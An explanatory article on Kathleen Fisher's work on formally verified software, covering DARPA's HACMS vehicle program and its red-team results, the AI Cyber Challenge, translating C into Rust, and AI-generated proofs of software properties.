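# Kathleen Fisher on formally verified software and AI for cyber defense

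## Who is Kathleen Fisher, and what are formal methods?

Kathleen Fisher is an American computer scientist who works on programming languages and ways of proving that software behaves as intended. Since February 2026 she has run the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. Before that she directed the computing office of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Her central claim is that engineers already know how to build software that is far less vulnerable to attack, but the industry and its customers choose not to.

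She usually makes the point by comparing software to a house. At a DARPA colloquium in June 2025, she said that the doors and windows are open and that locks exist, but "we are choosing not to use that technology", according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025). In *'A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception'*, an interview for the security company Darktrace's magazine, she blamed "learned helplessness", in which people take for granted that software is vulnerable and wait for the next attack. She added that nobody properly counts the cost of leaving the flaws in place.

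DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, told the same colloquium that it was "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era", Military Embedded Systems reported. Fisher made a narrower claim, telling reporters that a well-resourced attacker could probably still get in, but that the attack would be much harder and defenders would have more time.

Her claim also concerns only some of the ways an attacker can get into a system. A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker might use, and an exploit is an attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain unauthorized access or control. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a paper on the DARPA program that applied formal methods to vehicle software, gives an example from 2011. The security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage made a digital song that played perfectly on a PC but acted as an exploit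 on the CD player of one car. Extra data in the file used a vulnerability in the player's software to overflow a buffer (a block of memory of fixed size), which let the researchers run their own code in the car.

A memory-safe language prevents this. Its programs cannot read or write memory in ways the language forbids, so a memory-safe player could not have written past the end of the buffer. Java and JavaScript enforce memory safety, but C, which is used for much low-level software, does not. A computer can also be compromised through a weak password, a bad configuration, a dishonest user or a hardware fault, but Fisher and her co-authors set those aside to concentrate on mistakes in code.

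### From telephone records to DARPA

Fisher earned her doctorate at Stanford in 1996 under John Mitchell, with a thesis on type systems for object-oriented languages. A type system is a set of rules about which operations can be used on which kinds of data, and a compiler can check many of these rules before a program runs. She then went to AT&T Labs. In Building Better Systems' *Dr. Kathleen Fisher*, she recalls that her new employers soon asked why they had hired a language theorist.

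Fisher designed small programming languages for particular jobs. The first, Hancock, was for statisticians who built profiles of customers from some 350 million telephone calls a day, largely to catch fraud. They had been spending their time on low-level programming and could keep only two bytes of information per customer. With Hancock, they described what they wanted to know about one customer, the compiler produced efficient code, and they could keep 120 bytes.

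Describing the incoming data was still painful, and the data never quite matched its description. So Fisher started PADS, a language for describing data. From one description, PADS generates several tools, including a parser, the part of a program that turns raw input into structured data. When a record breaks the rules (a dash where there should be a number, say), the parser keeps going, returns its best reading of the record, and notes where the data departs from the description.

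This matters for security because the song used to hack the car was malformed input. In a December 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Fisher compared using automatically generated parsers and memory safety to locking the front door. PADS, however, was meant for messy data rather than hostile data. She and her colleagues also extended it to infer a description from raw examples, which she concedes is hopeless if an adversary supplies the examples.

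In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), Fisher credits AT&T with teaching her to ask why a piece of research matters as well as whether it is good science. She was a program manager at DARPA from 2011 until July 2014, where she started HACMS, a program on vehicle software, and PPAML, a program on machine learning. She then taught at Tufts University and chaired its computer science department from 2016 to 2021.

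In October 2021 she returned to DARPA as deputy director of its Information Innovation Office (I2O), and she became director in May 2022, according to her DARPA staff page. According to ARIA, she oversaw a $500 million portfolio there, with more than 50 programs and more than 20 program managers. The portfolio included the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that automatically find and repair vulnerabilities.

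She left DARPA between August and November 2025. In August she spoke to reporters at the DEF CON hacker conference as I2O's director, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast page dated 22 September, still gave her that title, although the interviews may have been some weeks old by then. Lewin's *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (2025) reported that she was already heading the cybersecurity initiative at RAND, a research organization in California, when ARIA announced her appointment on 19 November.

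### How DARPA works

DARPA's program managers typically serve three to five years, a short term meant to create urgency. A manager with an idea has about an hour to explain to a council of the agency's leaders what the program would do, why DARPA should do it, what it would cost, how long it would take and how anyone would measure progress. If the council agrees, the manager pays outside teams to do the work. These teams can come from companies or universities, including those in other countries. HACMS had a team in Australia. Fisher told Building Better Systems that some council members thought her HACMS proposal was ridiculous because real systems were far too complicated to prove correct. She could point to two substantial pieces of software that other researchers had already proved correct.

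Fisher says DARPA's purpose is to take "technical risk off the table". It funds work to find out whether something can be done, so that nobody can later refuse it as impossible. She imagines a contractor telling a Pentagon purchasing officer that no company could meet a demand for machine-checked proofs, and the officer replying that graduate students have done it. When she says "we know how", she means that somebody has demonstrated it on a real system, not that every software company has the staff to do the same.

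### PPAML: programs that reason about chance

Fisher's other program of those years, Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning, began in March 2013. A probabilistic programming language lets a programmer describe how uncertain events produce the evidence, and then works backwards from the evidence to the likely cause. Suppose one machine in a hundred is faulty, and a warning light comes on in 90% of faulty machines and 5% of sound ones. In a simple invented language the whole model takes four lines:

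```
faulty = flip(0.01)
light  = flip(0.90) if faulty else flip(0.05)
observe(light)
return probability(faulty)
```

Each "flip" is a weighted coin. The third line records that the light is on, and the fourth computes the resulting probability of a fault. Of 10,000 machines, 585 would have the light on, 90 of them faulty and 495 working, so the probability is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. This calculation is easy to do by hand, but with hundreds of connected events it takes a specialist. The language is designed so that its inference engine does the calculation instead.

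DARPA (2013) announced that people who knew their own subject should be able to build machine learning applications without being experts in machine learning, and that the applications should need less data. Fisher compared this ambition to what high-level languages had done for programming fifty years earlier. As with Hancock, experts write down what they know and the compiler supplies the rest.

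DARPA's *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning* sets out a 46-month schedule in three phases. Fisher left after about 16 months, so other managers ran the program for the remaining 30 or so. Suresh Jagannathan, who had joined DARPA in September 2013, was presenting the program at a programming-languages conference by 2015, according to ECOOP's *PPAML*. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, received over $5.7 million to build a probabilistic programming language and the machine learning system around it.

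PPAML's impact is hard to judge. DARPA states in Fisher's biography that the program still benefits the Defense Department and American industry, but gives no example. The machine learning that spread over the next decade came mostly from neural networks and very large data sets, which is close to the opposite of the program's goal.

### What formal methods are

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving that it has stated properties, usually with proofs that a computer can check.

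The alternative is testing, but even a simple function can have too many possible inputs to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. A proof covers every input at once, just as a proof in algebra covers every number. Byron Cook, who leads this kind of work at Amazon and appeared with Fisher on The Cognitive Revolution, describes a proof as a finite argument about infinitely many cases. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a small set of accepted rules, so a simple program can check the whole argument, regardless of its length or whether a person or a machine found it.

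Finding the proof takes the most work, though computers have become much better at it. One common technique turns a question about a program into a very large logical formula, often with a separate true-or-false variable for every bit of the relevant memory. A solver then looks for values that would make the program go wrong. If none exist, the property being checked holds. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that ran prize-winning solvers from a ten-year span on the same 2011 computer. The best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds.

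Formal methods differ greatly in what they demand and what they give back. Fisher's example of the easy end is the type checker in Java. It confirms that a program never tries to add a number to a function, for instance, and the programmer need know nothing about how it does so. The guarantee is weak: a program can pass and still compute the wrong answer. (Programmers can also override the checker with a type cast, and then even the weak guarantee lapses.)

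Tools further along the range analyze code automatically for particular faults. Facebook's Infer took less than ten minutes to examine a change to the company's mobile apps, so developers could run it on every change before adding it to the codebase. To run that fast, it looked only for misuse of empty memory references and failure to release resources such as open files.

The interactive theorem prover is at the far end. A person builds a proof step by step while the machine checks each step. Such a proof can establish full functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires. CompCert, a compiler that translates C into the processor's instructions, comes with a proof of this kind that the translated program behaves as the original did. The compiler and proof together run to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher says this sort of work needs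 "PhD-level smarts", and in 2017 she and her co-authors put its limit at programs of around 100,000 lines.

They also wrote that verifying all software to this level was well beyond current capabilities and would probably remain so. Her talk of unused locks is therefore best read as a claim about the whole range of methods. Ordinary programmers can use memory-safe languages and generated parsers. Full proofs are for the few components on which everything else depends, such as seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs separate from each other.

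### Specification, assumption and proof

A proof about software always proves a specific property under certain conditions. Suppose a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining part. Given two positions in the list, lo and hi, it computes the middle as (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down.

The specification is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Here it might be that whenever lo is at least zero and no greater than hi, the result is between lo and hi, inclusive. A program that meets this specification cannot look outside the list.

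The proof starts from the fact that lo is no greater than hi. Their sum is therefore at least twice lo and at most twice hi, so half the sum lies between lo and hi. Rounding down cannot take it below lo, because lo is a whole number.

The assumption is that the computer adds as people do on paper, with no largest number. Many computers store such positions in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1.5 billion and hi is 2 billion, their sum exceeds this limit and, on typical hardware, wraps round to a negative number. The computed middle is then about minus 397 million, far outside the list, and a program in C may read memory it should never access. The proof contains no mistake, but it does not apply to that machine because its assumption is false there. The programmer can fix this by computing lo + (hi − lo) / 2, which never exceeds the limit, and proving the new version correct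 for 32-bit arithmetic.

The specification is also weak, because a program that always returned lo would satisfy it but be useless for finding the middle. Fisher and her co-authors warn that the results of formal methods in general hold only where the assumptions do, and that the guarantee may be weaker than the user needs.

CompCert ran into the first of these. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with random programs, had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that the proof did not yet cover and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct. The developers later fixed and verified the front end. The proof did cover CompCert's middle stages, and Regehr's team found no errors there after about six years of processor time, though they found errors in the middle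 stages of every other compiler they tested.

Engineers can prove some of the assumptions, but never all of them. Cook points out that a proof about a program usually assumes the processor works correctly, and a proof about the processor would assume the laws of physics. Fisher is not troubled by relying on physics. She says people also assume that the air in a room will not all rush into one corner, though in theory it could. An attacker would instead look for an operating system that responds in a way the proof did not allow for, or a chip that does not match its published description.

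## What did HACMS show about securing software by proof?

HACMS, or High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, was a DARPA program to test whether proof could keep skilled attackers out of real vehicles. Between 2012 and 2017, the agency paid researchers to rebuild the software of a quadcopter, a helicopter and several ground vehicles. It also paid a red team (security experts who attack a system to test it) to try to break in. The main account is a 2017 paper by Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, who all ran the program and so were judging their own work. The red team wrote a separate report, which is a useful check on theirs.

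### The threat model and the first attacks

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. In their threat model, the HACMS researchers assumed an attacker who could not touch the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its design and all its source code. They concentrated on remote attacks because these can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area, while physical attacks on that scale would take far more resources. To limit the work, they also assumed the hardware was correct.

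The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. For the aircraft pair, they developed their tools on a hobby quadcopter with open-source software. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Only Boeing's engineers could see the helicopter's code.

Before any rebuilding, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. It took over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who worked on both aircraft, report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to cyberattack,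 according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

### Three rounds of rebuilding

The program had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the red team checked whether the vehicles still did their job and how hard they were to break into.

In phase 1, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They used Ivory, a small language that produces C code but leaves out the features that make C dangerous. It has no pointer arithmetic, for instance, and every array has a fixed length. After 16 months they had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and had proved three properties of the whole system:

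- The software is memory safe.
- The quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- Any well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

These three properties are much weaker than full functional correctness, since the software could satisfy them all and still steer badly. But they rule out the most common ways for attackers to break in, and after six weeks with the source code the red team had not managed to disrupt the quadcopter by radio. The new version lacked some features of the old one, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation between waypoints.

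Few manufacturers can rewrite all their code, so phase 2 added unverified software. The team gave the quadcopter a second computer to match the helicopter's layout. A flight computer kept the aircraft stable, and a mission computer communicated with the ground. The researchers installed seL4 on the mission computer and configured it to isolate two partitions, one containing the critical code and the other containing Linux and a camera program.

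This time the red team also got root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition on both aircraft. After six weeks, it could not break out of that partition or disrupt either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software.

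Launchbury compared this to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes, and Fisher calls it a cyber-retrofit. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the process in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Engineers first run the whole existing system inside a virtual machine on seL4, which adds no security by itself. They then split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and finally rewrite the most critical pieces. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, did most of this work on the helicopter.

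Phase 3 added geofencing, a monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a set area. The researchers proved the helicopter's geofencing code functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. They then tried two attacks outside the original threat model, one by a dishonest maintenance worker with a USB stick and one through a camera that arrived with malware already inside. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave the set area.

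The USB attack had worked on the older software. McKenna (2017) explains in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* that the virus spread from the flight-data logger to the camera controls and commanded the camera to fold away. The camera was guiding the aircraft, so the crew had to abandon the mission. In the rebuilt helicopter, the logger and the camera had separate partitions, and the virus stayed in the logger.

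### When did the red team attack the helicopter in flight?

DARPA often cites a test in which the red team attacked the helicopter with pilots aboard, but accounts disagree on the date. ARIA dates it to 2014. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article for the US Army, places the HACMS helicopter tests in 2016. DARPA's case study puts the flight at the end of the program, and McKenna reported in August 2017 that the demonstrations had taken place earlier that year.

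February 2017 is almost certainly the right date for the phase 3 attacks. Klein and colleagues, whose group built seL4, describe two matching attacks that month at a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona. The date also fits the schedule, since the red team's contract began in August 2012 and three 18-month phases from then end in February 2017. According to the dated log in Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, seL4 was only just running on the helicopter's computers in March 2014, and the helicopter flew successfully with it in July 2015.

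DARPA writes that two test pilots were aboard the aircraft and that the team was willing to risk their lives. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who never touched the controls. But a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and take over, so the people aboard did not depend entirely on the proofs.

### Why an attack from the camera stops there

On the unprotected quadcopter, the red team entered over Wi-Fi and reached the Linux system that ran the camera. From there it used a memory flaw to overwrite the drone's encryption keys with its own, and then replaced the ground station. The rebuilt mission computer has this layout, in simplified form:

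```
ground station <-> radio driver <-> crypto <-> network driver <-> flight computer
                                      ^
                                      |
                                      v
                            Linux (camera, Wi-Fi)
```

An attacker with root access to Linux could send the flight computer a false command if they stole the keys, but the keys are in the crypto component's memory. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a channel only if it holds a capability, a kind of permit that the kernel stores and checks. Linux has no capability for that memory, and root access doesn't help because it gives control only over Linux, not over seL4, which runs underneath.

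The attacker might try to write directly to the network driver, but Linux has no channel to it. The attacker might also try to obtain more capabilities, but the seL4 team proved that no component can gain authority or change data beyond what the system's access policy allows. The proof of functional correctness also rules out bugs in the kernel's code that would let an attacker bypass those limits, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

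Linux has only one channel, which carries image data to the crypto component. The attacker can send anything through it, but the crypto component forwards only authenticated commands to the flight computer, and the attacker cannot create an authenticated command without the key.

This last step depends on the crypto component working correctly, which Klein and colleagues assume. Its developers wrote it in Ivory, which rules out memory errors but not logic errors. Isolation also doesn't ensure that the camera's data is accurate. The helicopter can circle a point that its camera has picked out, so a hacked camera could misdirect it without leaving its partition. The mission software therefore has to check the data it receives from the camera.

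### What the red team found

*The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report by Draper Laboratory's red team, confirms the program's main result. The team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or escapes from isolation in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. It judged that the vehicles resisted most attacks to a degree "rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

But the red team also found vulnerabilities that remained at the end of the program. One aircraft broke through its geofence because the specification did not match what people meant by staying inside the area. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modeled its braking badly. These were failures of specification, which a correct proof does not prevent.

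The results were worse for radio communication. For nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles' communications, the red team found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the new ones. The program had decided early on to leave much of communications security out of scope, and its tools did not guarantee secure cryptographic protocols. The red team also found a replay attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine command and sends it again later. The copy is well formed and carries valid authentication, so the proof that the quadcopter drops bad messages does not rule out the attack.

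Draper Laboratory also warned that non-experts may think the tools guarantee more than they do, and so build an insecure system.

The program's accounts are more favorable than the red team's. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, writes that after the first assessment the red team could not disrupt the rebuilt aircraft in any test. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. They quote the red team's praise but leave out its criticism of communications. The program and the red team may partly be counting different things, since the program treated some flaws as out of scope and the red team's summary does not identify the aircraft that broke its geofence. Still, the program's accounts do not mention that critical vulnerabilities remained.

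### Is the software "unhackable"?

DARPA's 2025 overview, *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, says that a proof that software does what it should "implies someone cannot hack it". Darren Cofer, who led the HACMS work at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, told reporters in 2017 that his team had proofs that its systems contained no exploitable vulnerabilities.

The proofs do not cover every attack. They assume correct hardware, and the original threat model excluded physical access. An attacker can always jam the radio, and the designers can then only decide how the aircraft should behave when it loses contact. Someone who steals an authorized operator's identity can send any command, including one to crash the aircraft. The confidentiality proof for seL4 also leaves out timing channels, where one program works out another's secrets from how long operations take.

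Much of the software had no full proof either. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the tools could not yet prove the whole system secure, and that the link between the kernel's theorems and the aircraft's security was still informal.

DARPA also points out that nobody has hacked the system since. In August 2021, it invited hackers at DEF CON to attack the quadcopter, and they failed, according to Gernot (2021) on the seL4 mailing list. DARPA does not state how many people tried, for how long or with what access, so the failed attacks add little to the evidence from the red team's six-week tests.

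### What the proofs cost

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. Proving it correct took another 11, and the team spent nine more improving its general-purpose proof tools.

Fisher and colleagues collected figures for other verified software:

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Person-years |
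|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (kernel) | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| CertiKOS (hypervisor) | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC (cryptography) | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
| RockSalt (browser sandbox) | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |
| CompCert (compiler) | 42,000 with proof | included | not given | 3 |

They call seL4 something of an outlier. It stands out for the total amount of work it required, though RockSalt needed twice as much proof per line of code.

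CompCert, the verified C compiler, took less than a quarter as long as seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a compiler's specification is short because it only requires the translated program to behave as the original did, but there is no such short statement of what a kernel should do. Second, a compiler works in separate stages, and CompCert's author could prove its more than ten stages one at a time, but the parts of a kernel depend on each other too closely for that.

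The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++. Proving that much code correct at seL4's rate would take about 4.2 million lines of proof and 96 person-years, so the HACMS teams relied on isolation and safe languages for most of the software.

Whether 11 person-years is a lot of work depends on the comparison. Klein and colleagues later put all the proofs specific to seL4 at 18 person-years, and development took another two, for a total of 20. A similar kernel without proofs took six, so the verified one took about 3.3 times as much work. They also estimate that certifying a kernel of this size to the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, would take about 46 person-years and provide weaker evidence. Others can also reuse the proofs. Klein and colleagues estimate that a new system that fits the HACMS design would need extra proof work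 measured in person-weeks, though engineers would still have to divide up and partly rewrite the old software.

### Why adoption was slow

Besides the effort involved, a shortage of experts was an obstacle. In 2006, researchers estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. The name could also put people off. When an engineer at Amazon wanted colleagues to try model checking, a technique that automatically explores every state a design can reach, he called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

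Verified software also tends to run somewhat slower. Programmers usually speed up critical code by adding special cases, but each one needs its own proof, so verification teams stop adding them once the software is fast enough. The slowdown can be small. In a standard test of passing a message between programs, seL4 took 227 processor cycles, against 206 for an unverified kernel. The time a proof takes may matter more to a company, because a rival can release a product before the proof is finished.

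Society has not traditionally held software makers responsible for flaws in their code. Fisher and colleagues argue that verification might become a very good investment in some industries if companies had to pay for the damage those flaws cause. This fits her view that insecure software is partly a choice. AI may make proofs cheaper and reduce the need for experts, but companies would still need a reason to want proofs.

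### From demonstration to military use

Fisher and her co-authors hoped that the military would start to require proofs when it bought software. Companies would then build up the skills to supply them and use the same skills for civilian products such as pacemakers. At first, Congress only directed the Defense Department to study tools from programs like HACMS, without requiring anyone to buy verified software. Fisher credits HACMS with that directive, which is in section 1657(c)(3) of the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act.

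DARPA kept funding the work, and by 2025 it had grouped the later programs under the name Resilient Software Systems. One of them, PROVERS, is developing tools to help ordinary engineers design software that is easier to prove correct. Another, Assured Micropatching, repairs embedded software whose source code is no longer available. The armed services have received many of the tools, but DARPA said in April 2025 that "broad adoption is needed".

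Mills and colleagues are blunter in their Army article, calling the successes of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". In one of those successes, a 2024 test on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, the red team broke in but could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. Mills and colleagues also cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but they do not explain the calculation. Two of the three authors worked for DARPA's director or advised the director on the Army's behalf.

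By then the Army was planning a larger trial with DARPA, and the Air Force and Navy were also taking part. The trial would cover a whole line of purchases instead of a single vehicle. In 2026, bringing formal methods into a military project still required specialists, custom work to fit the tools to the project's software, and close coordination with its developers.

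## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Fisher thinks AI helps both attackers and defenders, and that the outcome depends on what defenders do with it. Asked on The Cognitive Revolution in December 2025 whether AI would mainly help novices, invent new attacks or let hackers work on many targets at once, she answered "all of the above". She said AI helps every kind of attacker, from beginners running other people's scripts to governments, at every stage of an attack. She knows some of the world's best reverse engineers, who work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, and they were shocked at how much the tools could do on their own.

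AI can also repair flaws and rewrite old code to a much higher standard. Fisher called this "a question of motivation more than a question for technology", and compared it to the year 2000 problem. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would have confused 2000 with 1900. Organizations fixed the code in time, and little went wrong. Fisher said she doesn't know when people will take insecure software as seriously, since attacks have been getting worse for about 20 years without prompting a similar effort.

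The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because the date problem was one known kind of mistake with a fixed deadline, while insecure software involves many kinds of mistakes and has no deadline. Nora Ammann, who runs a program on AI and formal methods at ARIA, makes the same comparison in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, but concedes that nobody knows the date this time.

The interviewer also asked whether the next generation of models would write secure code better than any human. Cook said yes. Fisher talked about incentives instead. She said someone has to reward good code, discourage bad code, and replace the bad code in critical infrastructure with good code. She wants a benchmark that scores AI-written code on security and formal verification, so that the leading AI companies compete on it. If society committed fully to fixing software, she said, hardware and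 people could become the source of almost all vulnerabilities before long.

Since moving to ARIA, Fisher has talked more about combining AI with formal methods than about attackers. In a May 2026 ARIA interview, she predicted that AI would speed up research most in fields where people can tell immediately whether a result is right, such as mathematics and computer science. Proof checking fits that description well, but much of the defensive work so far has instead checked whether a program still crashes, which is a weaker test.

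### Finding and patching flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025, with $29.5 million in prizes. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair vulnerabilities in other software without human help. The organizers took real open-source projects, planted flaws in them, and gave every team the same code. Darktrace reported that nearly 40 teams entered the August 2024 semifinal and that seven advanced, each receiving $2 million to improve its system.

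The designs differed, but a typical system works like this:

1. It compiles the program with extra checks that stop it as soon as it misuses memory.
2. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of inputs, keeping and altering the ones that reach new parts of the code. A language model reads the code and suggests inputs that random changes would rarely produce.
3. When the program crashes, the system saves the input and traces the crash to its cause.
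4. A language model writes a patch.
5. The system rebuilds the program, confirms that the saved input no longer crashes it, and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model tries again.

In the semifinal, the teams together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA. In the final, whose results were announced in August 2025, they found 54, more than three quarters of those planted, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori. DARPA released four of the seven systems as open source that day and said the other three would follow.

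These totals combine the work of all seven teams, so a user of any one system should expect lower numbers. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, because only the planted flaws were known in advance.

A patch that passes its tests can still be wrong. Suppose a fuzzer crashes this C function by giving it a name 40 characters long, and a model adds the marked line:

```
void save_name(char *src, int len) {
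    char name[16];
    if (len > 16) return;      /* the patch */
    memcpy(name, src, len);
}
```

The function now rejects the 40-character name, and the ordinary tests pass. But an attacker who can set len to −1 still gets past the check, because −1 is less than 16. The copying function treats its length as an unsigned number, so on a 64-bit machine it reads −1 as about 18 billion billion and writes far past the end of the buffer. An attempt to prove that the copy always fits would fail, because the proof would have to cover every value of len, including −1.

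Fuzzers also miss flaws that never cause a crash, such as a login page accepting an expired password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs, cases where software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Two of the four were to have the model read the code for flaws, and to have it attempt an informal proof that the code was correct and see where the argument failed.

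By 2026, finding a software flaw had become much easier than fixing it. Anthropic's models had found more than 10,000 flaws by May, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reported that the volunteers and companies who maintain open-source software had become a major bottleneck. This favors attackers for a while, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

### Translating C into Rust

Translation can remove a whole class of flaws at once. DARPA's TRACTOR program aims to turn C automatically into Rust, a memory-safe language, and it wants idiomatic Rust, the kind a skilled Rust programmer would write. A few lines of C show why that is hard:

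```
int sum(int *p, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    while (n-- > 0) total += *p++;
    return total;
}
```

This function adds up n numbers starting at the address p. Nothing in the code connects n to the real size of the array, so if another part of the program passes 10 for an array of 8, the function reads two numbers from whatever follows the array in memory. A literal translation into Rust would have the same flaw, because it would keep the bare address and put the code in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust allows unchecked memory access.

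The idiomatic version is shorter:

```
fn sum(items: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    items.iter().sum()
}
```

Here "items" is a slice, which carries its own length, so the function cannot run past the end. To produce this version, the translator has to work out that p and n belong together, which isn't explicit in the C code, and then change every call to the function. In a large program, it must also work out which part is responsible for each piece of memory and when that part can release it.

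Cook told The Cognitive Revolution that proving two programs equivalent is one of the easier jobs in formal methods, because the old program serves as the specification. But the new program should not copy what the old C program did when it overran its memory, so the proof has to be limited to inputs that the old one handled without memory errors. The new program would also keep any logic errors in the old one, since the translation is supposed to preserve them.

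When Fisher described TRACTOR in that interview, she gave its goal but no results. Limited evidence from elsewhere suggests that code can be translated and verified together quickly. The AI company Harmonic has extended its Aristotle system to check C code against stated requirements, and EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) describes an exercise at a fusion research facility in San Diego in which code was converted and verified in four hours. One exercise is weak evidence about the millions of lines of C that most need replacing.

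Rust's guarantee also depends on its compiler. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a five-line program, entirely in safe Rust, that read memory after the program had released it. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years. This probably matters little for translated code, since most attackers can choose only the data a program receives, not its source code. It matters more for any service that runs Rust written by strangers and relies on the compiler to contain it.

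### Writing the proof as well

A machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee of the three, but as seL4 showed, it took people too much work to be practical for most software. Cook explained why AI could change this. Suppose a program reads an array of n items in order:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    read a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

To prove that the program never reads outside the array, someone has to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here "i is between 0 and n" works. It is true at the start, when i is 0. It stays true because the loop continues only while i is less than n, so adding one cannot take i past n. Whenever the program reads a[i], i is therefore at least 0 and less than n, so a[i] is inside the array.

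This invariant is easy to spot, but few people can find the right one in real programs. A language model can suggest a candidate for an automatic solver to check. A bad guess fails the check and wastes only some computing time. Kleppmann (2025) likewise argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model "hallucinates" nonsense when writing a whole proof, because the proof checker will reject it.

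The largest example so far came in October 2026. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They converted each of the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many inputs and look for crashes, into a specification that no input should cause a crash. Claude then wrote the proof.

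EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a guarantee that, at 239 points where a test enters the libraries, the program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They are 375 times as long as the seL4 proof, though machine-written proofs may well be wordier than those written by people.

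The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Google's large-scale fuzzing service was already testing these libraries, so this is good evidence that proof finds bugs that testing misses.

The guarantee is narrower than seL4's. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and the proofs cover only the code those 239 tests can reach. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. But the researchers compiled it for RISC-V processors, and most phones and PCs use other processors, which run different compiled code.

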